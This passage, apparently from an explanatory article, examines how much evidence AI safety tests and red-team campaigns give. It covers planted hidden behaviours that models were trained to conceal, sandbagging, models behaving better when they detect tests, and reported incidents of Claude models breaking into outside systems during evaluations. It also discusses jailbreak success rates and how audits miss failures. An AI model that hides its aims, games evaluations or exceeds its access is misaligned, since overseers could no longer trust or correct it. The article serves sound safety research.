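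Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one is even harder. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, a test on AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the change. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, and assumes failure rates based on published estimates. Kaur admits that the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless questions, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The bounds also treat the prompts as independent, though many come from the same templates. Ignoring this design effect makes the bounds too optimistic.

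Kaur measured how closely two of the suites resemble real use by comparing them with 9,089 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were a little over three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Most of those messages were ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how close the benchmarks are to what attackers send.

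Developers could report their results better with little extra work. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful results among 328 prompts. But the testers had drawn five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful answers, so nobody can work out how often a user would have received a harmful answer. Kaur read nine such documents and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

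### One campaign is one trial

Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the formula for campaigns by counting the prompts within a campaign as separate trials, which exaggerates the evidence in the evaluator's favour. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

A high false-alarm rate makes even several clean campaigns weak evidence. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, five clean campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6, which is less than a single clean campaign does when q₀ = 0.1. The 0.85 is also illustrative rather than measured.

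Measuring q₁ takes a positive control, a model that definitely has the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teaming succeeds against them. By the restart bound, if a campaign succeeds in ten tries out of ten, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that q₁ is above 74%. Concluding with the same confidence that it is above 90% takes 29 successes in 29 tries. Measuring q₀ is harder, because someone first has to be sure that a model is acceptably safe.

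### Borrowing a success rate

A tester without a positive control might take q₁ from published attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such rates are often not comparable even with each other. To be comparable, the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure that quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new attack succeeded for 89% of requests and Greedy Coordinate Gradient for 31%, but the new attack was given 392 answers per request and the older one only one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that repeating 160 plain requests 50 times each, with very random sampling, got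 at least one harmful answer from Llama 2 7B Chat for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

The same mismatch can inflate an estimate of detection power. If the positive control gets 392 tries per prompt and the real search gets one, a failure that occurs on 1% of tries will show up 98% of the time in the control and 1% of the time in the search.

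Errors by the judge also distort the rates. In one of their calculations, two models each fail on half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. The measured failure rates are still 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms with the first and mostly missed failures with the second.

Many test prompts are also mislabelled as harmful. One data set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the data set's ten prompts on political activities. A perfectly safe model would answer most such questions, so these prompts raise both q₀ and q₁.

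### Auditors who know that something is there

Researchers have measured detection power directly by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without being told what it had been trained to do, and three found the hidden behaviour. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

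Three successes in four tries show only that detection power is above about 25%, at 95% confidence. Each team's level of access matters more here than the average success rate, because an outside red-teamer who can only chat with a model is in the same position as the team that failed. In a similar game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors with only chat-style access couldn't identify the models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

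Human auditors can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

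The auditor investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if a judge decided that any of the ten was right. There were 16 runs per model for each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
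| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many answers that the model was forced to begin in a chosen way | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote varied prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to use the same techniques by itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall than the best three.

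Success depended strongly on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then taught not to confess by the weaker method, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then taught by the stronger method. For the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Detection rates varied even more between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. It rarely found that a model gave only praise to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor could read messages the model wrote as the user, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then found the selective praise in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with the weaker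 training against confessing. The average q₁ of 35.5% is therefore a poor guide to q₁ for a particular failure mode, especially one with a narrow trigger.

Suppose we count a run without a correct guess as clean and ignore false alarms. If the auditor's detection rate is 35.5%, one clean run lowers the probability that a model has a planted behaviour from 50% to 39%. At a rate of 22.2%, it lowers it only to 44%. Ignoring false alarms is generous to the search. Every model had a planted behaviour and every run ended in ten guesses, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to pursue false leads.

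### Planted and natural failures

All of this assumes, like Mills's method, that planted failures are as easy to find as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that theirs are easier. Each came from brief training on a single subject, which earlier work had found leaves a small, readable trace inside the model. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might leave a less distinct trace, or none. But a natural failure mode needn't come with any training to conceal it, which might make it easier to find. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and this may well differ between failure modes.

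The error can be large. Suppose a campaign finds 90% of planted failure modes but only 30% of natural ones, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A tester who relies on the planted ones will think that three clean campaigns have divided the odds that a failure mode exists by 729, when they have divided them by about two.

Kaur points out that q₁ will be too high if the target behaves better when it detects signs of a test and the positive control doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the target can recognise this kind of campaign, and that it behaves perfectly in all three if it can. The clean results then only halve the odds, because a target that recognises the campaigns would produce them anyway. More campaigns of the same kind won't help. A positive control that has learned to hide its failures would give a fairer estimate, but only if it hides them as well as the target does.

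### Searches for real incidents

Sometimes the known failures occurred naturally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked. It came to light in August, while staff were collecting material for an outside evaluator.

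Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is stronger validation than most clean results have. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the search has more than a 47% chance of detecting an incident like those four. Three of them had already turned up in an earlier automated search, so they may be easier to find than most. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no address in its transcript, and Claude would then never have seen it.

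The outside evaluator was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, though it found several of the supporting arguments weak, and part of its confidence came from weeks of use without a major incident. The January break-in involved an early version of the same model. It happened in an evaluation rather than ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict METR's evidence. But it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and weeks without a known incident are reassuring only if someone would have noticed one.

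Anthropic's later Risk Report covers misalignment more broadly, where a misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues there that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It bases this partly on its own search for such misalignment and partly on experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, which serve much the same purpose as planted errors. Anthropic concedes that misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find than the company expects.

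In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one or, in the terms used here, that q₁ was much larger than q₀.
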